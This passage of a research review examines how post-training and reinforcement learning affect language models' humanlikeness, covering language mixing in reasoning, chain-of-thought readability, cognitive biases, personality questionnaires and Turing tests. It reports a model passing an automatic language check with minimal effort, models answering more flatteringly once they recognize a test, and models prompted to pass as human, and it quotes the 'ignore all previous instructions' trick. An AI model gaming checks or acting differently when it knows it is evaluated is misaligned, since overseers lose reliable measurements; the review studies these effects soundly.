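| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (assistant) | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Assistants mixed languages least, probably because people write and prefer replies in one language. Most of the reasoning models mixed languages much more, though almost never on English problems. R1-Zero was the exception and mixed less than the corrected R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they always took the model's most probable next token, which can hide behavior that appears in ordinary sampling.

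Mixing languages sometimes helps. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points when it was prevented from using English. On questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, however, it did better when it had to stay in Chinese. In a smaller model, mixed-language attempts tended to receive higher rewards than the others in their group and became more common as training continued.

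Mixing languages may not make a model less humanlike. Bilingual people also switch languages, and many of QwQ's switches look like theirs, such as using the English name of a theorem in a Chinese sentence. A Chinese reader who knows no English would still find the reasoning harder to follow.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, for some languages, reinforcement learning on checked answers moves a model's reasoning away from the user's language and toward the language most common in pretraining. In *Think Natively* (2025), a model that received no reward for using the right language became more accurate but answered every question in English. Rewarding the right language doesn't always solve the problem. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that used just enough of the required language to pass an automatic check and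 often wrote the rest in Chinese or English.

### Can readers still follow the reasoning?

Most reasoning models still write readable reasoning if we judge it sentence by sentence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored reasoning from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text a person could easily follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the scores, and the test included only reasoning that led to correct answers on hard problems. Five models scored between 97.3% (Qwen3 235B) and 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the maximum. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%, even though its reasoning occasionally included Chinese.

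The scoring model gave scrambled text much lower scores, so it didn't rate all text highly. But a language model may be able to follow text that a person can't. R1-Zero was not among the five models, and developers may have corrected the others for readability, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Readable reasoning can still leave out steps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models the opening of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether they could finish the problem. They tested 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions, and averaged the weak models' accuracy over openings of different lengths.

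Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be less useful to weak models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, although Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for readability. Its reasoning is concise, which may leave gaps that a weak model has to fill. But accuracy and usefulness don't always conflict. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 was almost equally accurate and ranked third for usefulness.

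Developers can also train a model to express less hesitation in its reasoning. In *ExpThink* (2026), training for shorter reasoning reduced words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" by 79% and the average number of steps from 218 to 81. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%, so the model didn't need most of the phrases that had made it sound like a person thinking aloud.

These studies compare finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics problems, separately by reinforcement learning and by supervised training on worked solutions, and repeated each kind of training five times. To measure readability, they gave three other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict the answer it would reach. A negative number in the table's last column means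 that these predictions were worse after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

| | Base accuracy | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The base figures count a problem as solved if either the first or last answer was correct, because base models tend to keep writing after answering. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Copies of these two models from separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the supervised copies were, which suggests that each run changed the reasoning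 in a different way.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning drifts when a task is new to the model. Their results fit this, but they come from three very small models and one set of problems. Qwen also differs from the other two models in more than its starting accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also say that leading models' language has been drifting further from ordinary human writing, but they support this with examples rather than measurements over time.

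### New strategies or more reliable old ones?

A model could write plain English and still solve problems in ways that no person would. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds solutions that the base model couldn't produce. They gave each model many attempts per problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

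An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. The base model solves each problem in 1% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more problems if given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. They tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, coding and problems with images. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained model within 128 attempts.

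With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program must pass every test.

In a check of only two problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions probabilities similar to those of its own more typical solutions, which suggests that training had made familiar reasoning more frequent. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, may therefore change a model's strategies more than reinforcement learning does.

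Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues that may help explain these results. Its principle, "RL's Razor", is that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions that change the base model as little as possible. This is consistent with the proof that drift has no upper limit, because training can tend toward small changes even if nothing in the reward requires them.

Other researchers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Sullivan and Koller also cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, which found that models can develop new behavior when they train on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on problems in a planned order. The two positions may be partly compatible. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026)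 cites evidence that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills from earlier supervised training, so a solution could be new even if each of its steps was familiar. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training or more exploration might take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Even if training only selects from what the base model can already do, the result may not be humanlike. Some people solve the bat-and-ball problem by setting up an equation, but most don't. A model that sets one up every time differs from people only in how often it uses this strategy. Yue and colleagues' results are consistent with this kind of change, since training made successful methods more frequent and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

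### Does reasoning remove human biases?

Reinforcement learning on checked answers makes a model's final answers to checkable problems more accurate, and therefore usually less like a typical person's. In judgments, a model that reasons for longer might be expected to show less bias, because psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning can correct.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The test used 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Every decision came in a neutral version and in a version with a detail that sways people but shouldn't matter, such as an arbitrary number. The models chose an answer on a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times for each version. The score is

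score = direction × (average answer with the detail − average neutral answer) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The direction is +1 or −1, so a positive score always means the model moved the way people are supposed to. Suppose a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 5 in the neutral version. If a high number in the question moves the average to 7, the score is +0.2, a humanlike anchoring effect. If the average falls to 3, the score is −0.2. A model with a negative score is still biased, but in the opposite direction from people. A model unaffected by the irrelevant detail would score 0.

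| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring (estimates move toward an arbitrary number) | +0.16 |
| Availability (what comes to mind easily seems more likely) | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment (continuing a failing project) | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias (favoring evidence for an existing belief) | −0.14 |
| Framing (choices depend on whether options are described as gains or losses) | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion (losses count for more than equal gains) | −0.59 |

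Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction. All seven models had negative scores for the last four biases in the table, but with only five decisions per bias, framing was the only statistically reliable reversal. The reversal for loss aversion was larger, but the score varied widely between decisions.

In Kraishan's comparison, reasoning models were no less biased than non-reasoning models. The absolute values of their bias scores were 0.031 higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074. This difference could easily be due to chance, and even the lower end of the interval would mean only a small reduction in bias.

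Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias either, but the test covered a narrow range. Kraishan varied the reasoning limit up to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models used. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned for longer as the limit rose, and it averaged 620 tokens at the highest setting. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit. In Claude and GPT-5.1, more reasoning moved the scores slightly further from the human direction.

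The reversals need confirmation. Kraishan tested no people and took the direction of human bias from an existing benchmark, on which earlier models had shown mostly humanlike biases. The newer models might really have changed, and Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training for rational answers could have pushed them past neutral. But a mistake in the direction settings for some questions would also reverse every model's scores at once.

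Written reasoning is probably not the main cause of the reversals, if they are real, because the non-reasoning models showed them too. Qwen3's non-reasoning version had the most negative score for loss aversion, at −0.87. We would expect these scores from someone who always chooses the option with the higher average payoff, so a model may treat choices as calculations without writing any out.

Kraishan's comparison also can't show how reinforcement learning on checked answers affects biases. For Claude and GPT-5.1, it turned reasoning on and off in the same trained model, and the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs may differ in other parts of their training. The small loss for reasoning models in Psych-201 doesn't isolate the effect of this reinforcement learning either. A better test would give the same judgment tasks to a base model and to a copy whose only further training was on checked answers.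 DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero are nearly such a pair.

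## Personality questionnaires given to successive models

In a personality questionnaire, models describe themselves, whereas in the earlier experiments they solved problems, made choices or predicted what people would do. After post-training, their answers are steadier and more consistent with one another, as one person's would be, but the models also describe themselves more favourably than most people do. It is much less certain that these answers predict how a model behaves.

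### How psychologists score and check a questionnaire

Most of these studies measure the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (diligence and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). In the Big Five Inventory, people rate 44 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score for each trait is the average of their ratings for that trait's statements.

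Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the scorer subtracts those ratings from 6. If someone rates "is talkative" 4 and "tends to be quiet" 2, the second rating becomes 4, and the average gives an extraversion score of 4. If someone who agrees with everything rates both statements 4, the second rating becomes 2 and the score is 3. Reversing these items keeps a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for a trait.

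A questionnaire is reliable if its measurements are consistent. A common check is Cronbach's alpha, calculated for a trait with k statements as

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Alpha is about 0 if answers to the statements are unrelated and approaches 1 if they rise and fall together. It can be negative if they contradict one another. Psychologists usually consider 0.7 adequate.

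A reliable questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing, so psychologists also check its validity. Two extraversion questionnaires should agree (convergent validity), and an extraversion score should be less closely related to agreeableness (discriminant validity). Scores should also correlate with other measures as theory predicts (criterion validity); for example, more agreeable people should be less aggressive.

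### Coherent answers after post-training

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ran these checks on 18 models. They simulated 1,250 respondents with each model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with 25 ways of wording the instructions and answer options. The table shows convergent validity, the average correlation between two Big Five questionnaires.

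| | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Scores rose with size only among the post-trained models. From smallest to largest, the three post-trained PaLM models scored 0.69, 0.87 and 0.90. In most of the comparisons in earlier sections, post-training made models match people's choices less closely, but here it made their answers more coherent, as people's are.

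Fewer models passed the check for discriminant validity, which required a trait's correlation with the same trait on another questionnaire to exceed its correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-3.5 had a convergent correlation of 0.84 but a margin of only 0.28. Its scores on supposedly separate traits tended to rise and fall together, which could happen if the model were partly choosing answers by how flattering they were.

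### Profiles before and after post-training

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The models took the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, under different system prompts and sampling temperatures.

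The tuned models were estimated to score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Self-regulation also rose, while conscientiousness and extraversion did not change significantly.

After tuning, answers varied significantly less on every trait except agreeableness. Han and colleagues put the reduction at 40% to 45% in their introduction and at 60% to 66% in a figure, without explaining the difference. In the tuned models, self-regulation correlated positively with the four desirable traits and negatively with neuroticism, mostly as it does in people. The base models showed only some of these links. A general preference for flattering answers would produce the same pattern, so it isn't proof of a humanlike personality structure.

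### Does the flattery grow over time?

Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, collected published Big Five scores for 31 models released between October 2019 and November 2024. They converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined the five traits into an index of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself as others would approve:

index = (openness + conscientiousness + agreeableness − neuroticism − extraversion + 2) ÷ 5

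A model that scores at the midpoint of every scale has an index of 0.5. A straight line fitted to the data starts at 0.488 and rises by 0.0466 a year (p = 0.000012). Conscientiousness rose by 0.077 a year, agreeableness by 0.058 and openness by 0.032, while neuroticism fell by 0.055. Extraversion did not change significantly. The index counts extraversion as undesirable, which is unusual, but counting it as desirable would still give a rise of about 0.042 a year.

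The larger problem is that the questionnaires changed over time. The seven models released before 2023 all took tests in which they rated statements about themselves. Of the 24 later models, 15 took TRAIT, in which a model chooses what to do in a described situation. TRAIT seems to produce higher conscientiousness scores. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.86 on it, above GPT-4's 0.79 on the Big Five Inventory. Later models that took TRAIT also scored lower on extraversion than those that took other tests, with little overlap in scores. Both differences raise the index, so the change of test may explain part of the trend.

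The type of model also changed, from mostly base models to mostly post-trained ones. Cadei and Internò acknowledge that the tests and setups differed and recommend rerunning the same tests on every model.

Their data include scores for four OpenAI models on the same questionnaire, all from the same source. The table shows four of the traits on the original 1-to-5 scale.

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
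|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

This smaller comparison supports the trend at least up to GPT-4, but it is less clear that the trend continued. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, all from 2024, scored 3.0 to 3.4 on neuroticism and 3.9 to 4.0 on agreeableness. This is a less flattering profile than GPT-4's, although the scores come from a different study.

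Cadei and Internò suggest that the trend reinforces itself, because new models learn from text that earlier, agreeable models helped to write. They can't test this with their data, and more post-training could produce the same rise without a feedback loop.

### Answers change when the model can recognize the test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 was given 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores moved in the flattering direction on all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Neuroticism, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

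The likely reason is that a larger batch is easier to recognize as a personality test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Earlier answers could also have influenced later ones within a batch. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as a larger batch, even when it saw only one question, so recognition seems to matter by itself.

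Newer and larger models generally showed larger shifts. Increasing the number of questions from one to ten moved scores by 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3, and by 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Rewording the items made little difference, but phrasing them all in reverse roughly halved GPT-4's shift. A tendency to agree with statements may therefore explain some of the effect, but not all of it.

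People also flatter themselves on questionnaires, so the direction of the shift is humanlike. We can't directly compare its size with the shift in people, because people can't be made to forget each question before answering the next. The result also weakens comparisons between studies. By Cadei and Internò's formula, the change from one question to 20 would raise GPT-4's index by about 0.13, as much as the trend they found would raise it in nearly three years.

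### How steady are the answers?

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave 25 open models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions in 250 different orders, with the sampling temperature at zero in most experiments. Larger models gave more flattering answers, often outside the range typical of people, and their answers varied less between runs.

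Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions, which Tosato and colleagues consider serious instability. A standard deviation of 0.3 is not necessarily large, since a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth would have one. Tosato and colleagues did not ask people the same questions in 250 orders, so we don't know whether people's answers would vary less.

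Two changes that might be expected to steady the answers had mixed effects:

- **Reasoning** increased the variation in answers. Models wrote different justifications in different runs and reached different conclusions. Most also gave their chosen answers higher probabilities, so they became more confident within each run while agreeing less between runs.
- **Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation** made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller ones much less so.

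Some items, such as one about being depressed, make little sense for a model. Tosato and colleagues replaced these with descriptions of behavior, such as "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before. In other studies, stability depended on what the researcher changed. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found very little variation across five repeated tests in neutral conditions, but scores shifted when the prompt described a location or an event. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) found that neuroticism and extraversion scores also changed with sampling temperature.

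### Self-description and behavior

A personality questionnaire is useful for people partly because their scores help predict what they do. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the post-trained models' scores were related to aggression, mood and creativity much as people's are, but they measured these with more questionnaires. Han and colleagues tested behavior, using 12 instruction-tuned models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

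- **Risk-taking.** The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- **Stereotyping.** It matched names or terms from two social groups with positive and negative words.
- **Honesty.** It answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then stated it again on review. One measure compared its first confidence rating with its accuracy, and another compared the two ratings.
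- **Sycophancy.** It answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether it switched.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The share of links in the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, and only Qwen3's share was reliably above chance.

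This test may be too demanding for individual models because it relies largely on differences between repeated runs of the same model. A person who took a questionnaire 27 times would also give slightly different answers, and we wouldn't expect those differences to predict how many cards they turned over.

Han and colleagues' next experiment avoids this problem by creating large differences in self-description. Prompting models to act as an agreeable character strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness, but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. Prompting them to act as a self-controlled character raised their self-reported self-regulation, but did not reliably change their risk-taking. Such prompts can still affect what a model writes, as Serapio-García and colleagues found with social media posts. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing characters with pronounced traits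 described themselves almost identically after 6 and 18 turns of conversation, while observers' ratings of those traits declined.

A questionnaire validated on people hasn't been shown to measure the same thing in a model. The evidence that it works for people comes from differences between thousands of individuals and from links between their answers and their behavior. For models, most of the evidence comes from giving one model different prompts, and the links to behavior are mostly missing. The answers may be coherent only because of the model's knowledge of language, since it can learn from text that talkative people are usually outgoing. The scores do measure how a model describes itself under particular conditions, and post-training clearly changes that.

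*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes measuring traits from a model's internal activity instead of its questionnaire answers. The method records this activity when the model is asked to show a trait, when it is asked to avoid the trait, and when it is given a neutral prompt. The score depends on where the neutral activity falls between the other two. These scores changed less with rewording, but greater stability doesn't show that they measure a humanlike trait.

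### Kinder than the people they imitate

Models also give flattering answers when they answer as other people. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 406 questions, most from large social surveys, along with the demographic profiles of real respondents. They ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent. Their bias score is the average position of the models' answers minus that of people's answers, divided by the number of options.

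The average bias was 0.059 on questions about presenting oneself well and 0.066 on questions about avoiding harm. On a question with four options, each is a shift of about a quarter of one option. Every model leaned toward the benevolent answers on the first kind of question, and all but one did on the second. On questions about softening negative emotions, the average bias was close to zero. The text of the August 2026 draft gives the number of models as 18, but its main table lists 23. Averaging all 23 gives similar figures, 0.062 and 0.068.

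To find the source of the bias, Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Tuning increased the bias in the models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, most of all in the largest, and slightly reduced it in the 3-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues had reworded the survey questions, which could account for some of the gap between models and people, but not for the difference between base and tuned versions, since both answered the same questions.

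The bias also grew with size in the Qwen3 family. But across all the models, the more capable ones tended to be slightly less biased, and turning on reasoning reduced the bias in all three models where this was tested.

Li and colleagues then rewrote the profiles to describe selfish, antisocial people who tolerate harm. Three models became less benevolent on some subjects, such as how fair they expected others to be. But on self-presentation, helping others and avoiding harm, their answers never fell below the average for ordinary people. A convincing malicious character should score well below that average, so these models could not imitate part of the human range.

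Li and colleagues removed most of the average bias by correcting the output probabilities. They divided the probability of each answer under a person's profile by the α-th power of its probability under a neutral prompt, then rescaled the results to add up to one. An α of about 0.5 brought the averages close to people's, but an α of 1 overcorrected some of them, so choosing α requires human data.

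### One steady person or a varied population

Post-training makes a model describe itself more consistently. A base model may call itself outgoing in one questionnaire and shy in the next, which people don't usually do. The added consistency makes a chatbot meant to keep one character more like a person in this respect.

Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a population of people because the answers vary too little. Salecha and colleagues' conversions imply that people's trait scores have standard deviations of about 0.55 to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. The larger models in Tosato and colleagues' study varied less than that on single questions, and averaging several questions into a trait score would usually reduce the variation further.

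The typical profile of a post-trained model would be unusual in a person, since few people are so open, agreeable and calm at once. People's descriptions of themselves also usually match their behavior more closely than models' do.

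## Turing tests and what passing them shows

In a Turing test, unlike a personality questionnaire, a human judge tries to identify the machine. Recent language models have passed short versions of the test, mostly when given detailed instructions on what sort of person to play.

### The game with three players

Turing's game starts with a man and a woman exchanging written messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which of them is the woman while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the often-quoted pass mark, fooling 30% of interrogators after five minutes, comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

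The standard Turing test today still has three players. A person and a machine each try to convince an interrogator that they are the human. Many experiments use a simpler two-player version, in which the interrogator has one partner and judges whether it is human.

The three-party game should be harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In a two-party test, a judge can call everyone human, or no one, so a score of 50% has no fixed meaning. In one such test, judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, but they took real people for people in only 66%. In a three-party test, the judge must choose between the machine and a real person, so guessing would give the machine 50%.

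### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen tested four systems on 126 psychology undergraduates and, as a replication, on 158 people recruited through Prolific. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. Both studies had already appeared in their 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

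Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes to question both witnesses, in messages of at most 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that instant answers wouldn't reveal which witness it was. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

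Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included the rules, recent news and some facts that the participants would share, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked the persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

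The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, to check that the interrogators were paying attention, since a model could also pass if they weren't. ELIZA did significantly worse than chance in both groups, so the interrogators could tell a person from a machine when the machine was weak enough.

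ELIZA still won 23% of its games. Many of the interrogators who chose it as the human said it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. They were comparing it with modern chatbots, which behave differently, so its wins don't necessarily show that these interrogators were gullible.

A win rate that is "not significantly below chance" can be weak evidence. Llama with the persona won 45% of its 108 games against undergraduates, and by a simple calculation its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5 and Llama with the basic prompt also met the "not significantly below chance" criterion among Prolific participants, at 42% and 47%. The evidence for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger, because interrogators in both groups chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person.

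With nearly every strategy, the undergraduates were better interrogators than the Prolific participants. They may have benefited from talking to fellow students, whom they could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch. Even so, most of them chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over another student.

These figures don't show a clear trend across generations, because Jones and Bergen never gave GPT-4o the persona prompt in these studies. GPT-4o did have a persona in an earlier two-party test that they cite, and judges took it for human 77% of the time. The drop from 77% to 21% therefore reflects both a harder test and a weaker prompt. The only like-for-like comparison between OpenAI's models uses the basic prompt, with which GPT-4.5 won 36% of games and GPT-4o won 21%. This is consistent with newer models being better at imitating people, but it compares only two models.

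### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes gives people little time to tell a model from a human. For the 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which 205 new Prolific participants had to talk for the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 59.3% of its 150 games, Llama 55.6% of 151 and ELIZA 16.8% of 95. The two language models passed again, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant.

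All three rates are lower than the corresponding rates for Prolific participants in the five-minute study. Extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, since longer games against Llama in the five-minute studies also tended to end in more accurate verdicts. But Llama's fall from 65% to 56% could be due to chance. The drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is larger, but both the model and the game length changed, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5 is worse at passing as human.

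### How the models won

Turing imagined an interrogator asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Jones and Bergen found that real interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61%, and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. In 19% of games, they asked whether the witness was human.

Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love, so they can easily write another. Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators did either, and those who did may have been more skilled in other ways.

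Interrogators also gave mostly stylistic reasons for their verdicts. They mentioned language, including typos and slang, in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Some could only say that it felt right. Verdicts that mentioned a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so ignorance was one of the better signs of a human. A simulated participant who knows the melting point of aluminum to the degree would do badly in this test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge.

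Slang is a much less reliable sign of a human writer. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish, in which everyday speech differs markedly from the written standard. Judges cited colloquial language as evidence of a human in 23 verdicts, of which two were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. ChatGPT 5.2 had usually written the colloquial reply, while the human participant had written more formally.

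A machine can seem more human than people do partly because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI. A model instructed to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old may fit the idea of a person better than a real participant who writes in full sentences. The human witnesses had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people given the same instructions might have done as well as GPT-4.5.

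A win rate of 73% also means that GPT-4.5's conversations differed from people's in a way that interrogators picked up on. An interrogator who knew about the pattern and reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

### Default behavior and behavior on request

The same GPT-4.5 model won 36% of its games with one prompt and 73% with another. So there are at least two questions to ask about any model: how humanlike it is without being asked to be, and how well it can act human on request.

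The basic prompt already asks the model to pass for a person, so it doesn't measure default behavior. By default, ChatGPT and similar assistants say they are AI systems when asked, and would fail a Turing test immediately. The comparison is between a prompt that only asks the model to pass for a person and one that also tells it how to act.

Post-training can make a newer model less humanlike in ordinary use but more convincing when it is asked to pass as a person. It trains the model to give an assistant's tidy, knowledgeable answers by default, which can move its default behavior away from how people write and choose. But the model keeps much of what it learned in pretraining about, for example, how a bored teenager texts, and instruction tuning makes it better at following a description of one.

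Models' ability to act on request has limits. In the earlier evidence, persona prompts failed to recover the loss in predicting people's choices in Psych-201, and models asked to play selfish people still gave answers at least as kind as the average person's. A Turing test is easier in one respect, because the model needs only one believable character. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5's persona only once. Someone who read all 254 of its games would probably notice the same shy young person recurring, and repeated copies of one character would be a poor sample of undergraduates or any other group.

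Bergen's summary is that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish test is evidence that at least one newer model can work this out. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model, asked it for a suitable prompt, and used what it wrote, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It also listed things to avoid, many of them typical of chatbots, including balanced argument, textbook structure, bullet points and constant friendly validation.

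Language models' default style may be getting closer to people's. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used written answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving irony, lies and misunderstandings. The models had not been told to imitate people. The researchers kept only correct answers, paired each machine answer with a human one, and asked 3,824 people to judge one pair each. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. The researchers also gave the task to GPT-4 and GPT-5, with each model judging answers from its own generation.

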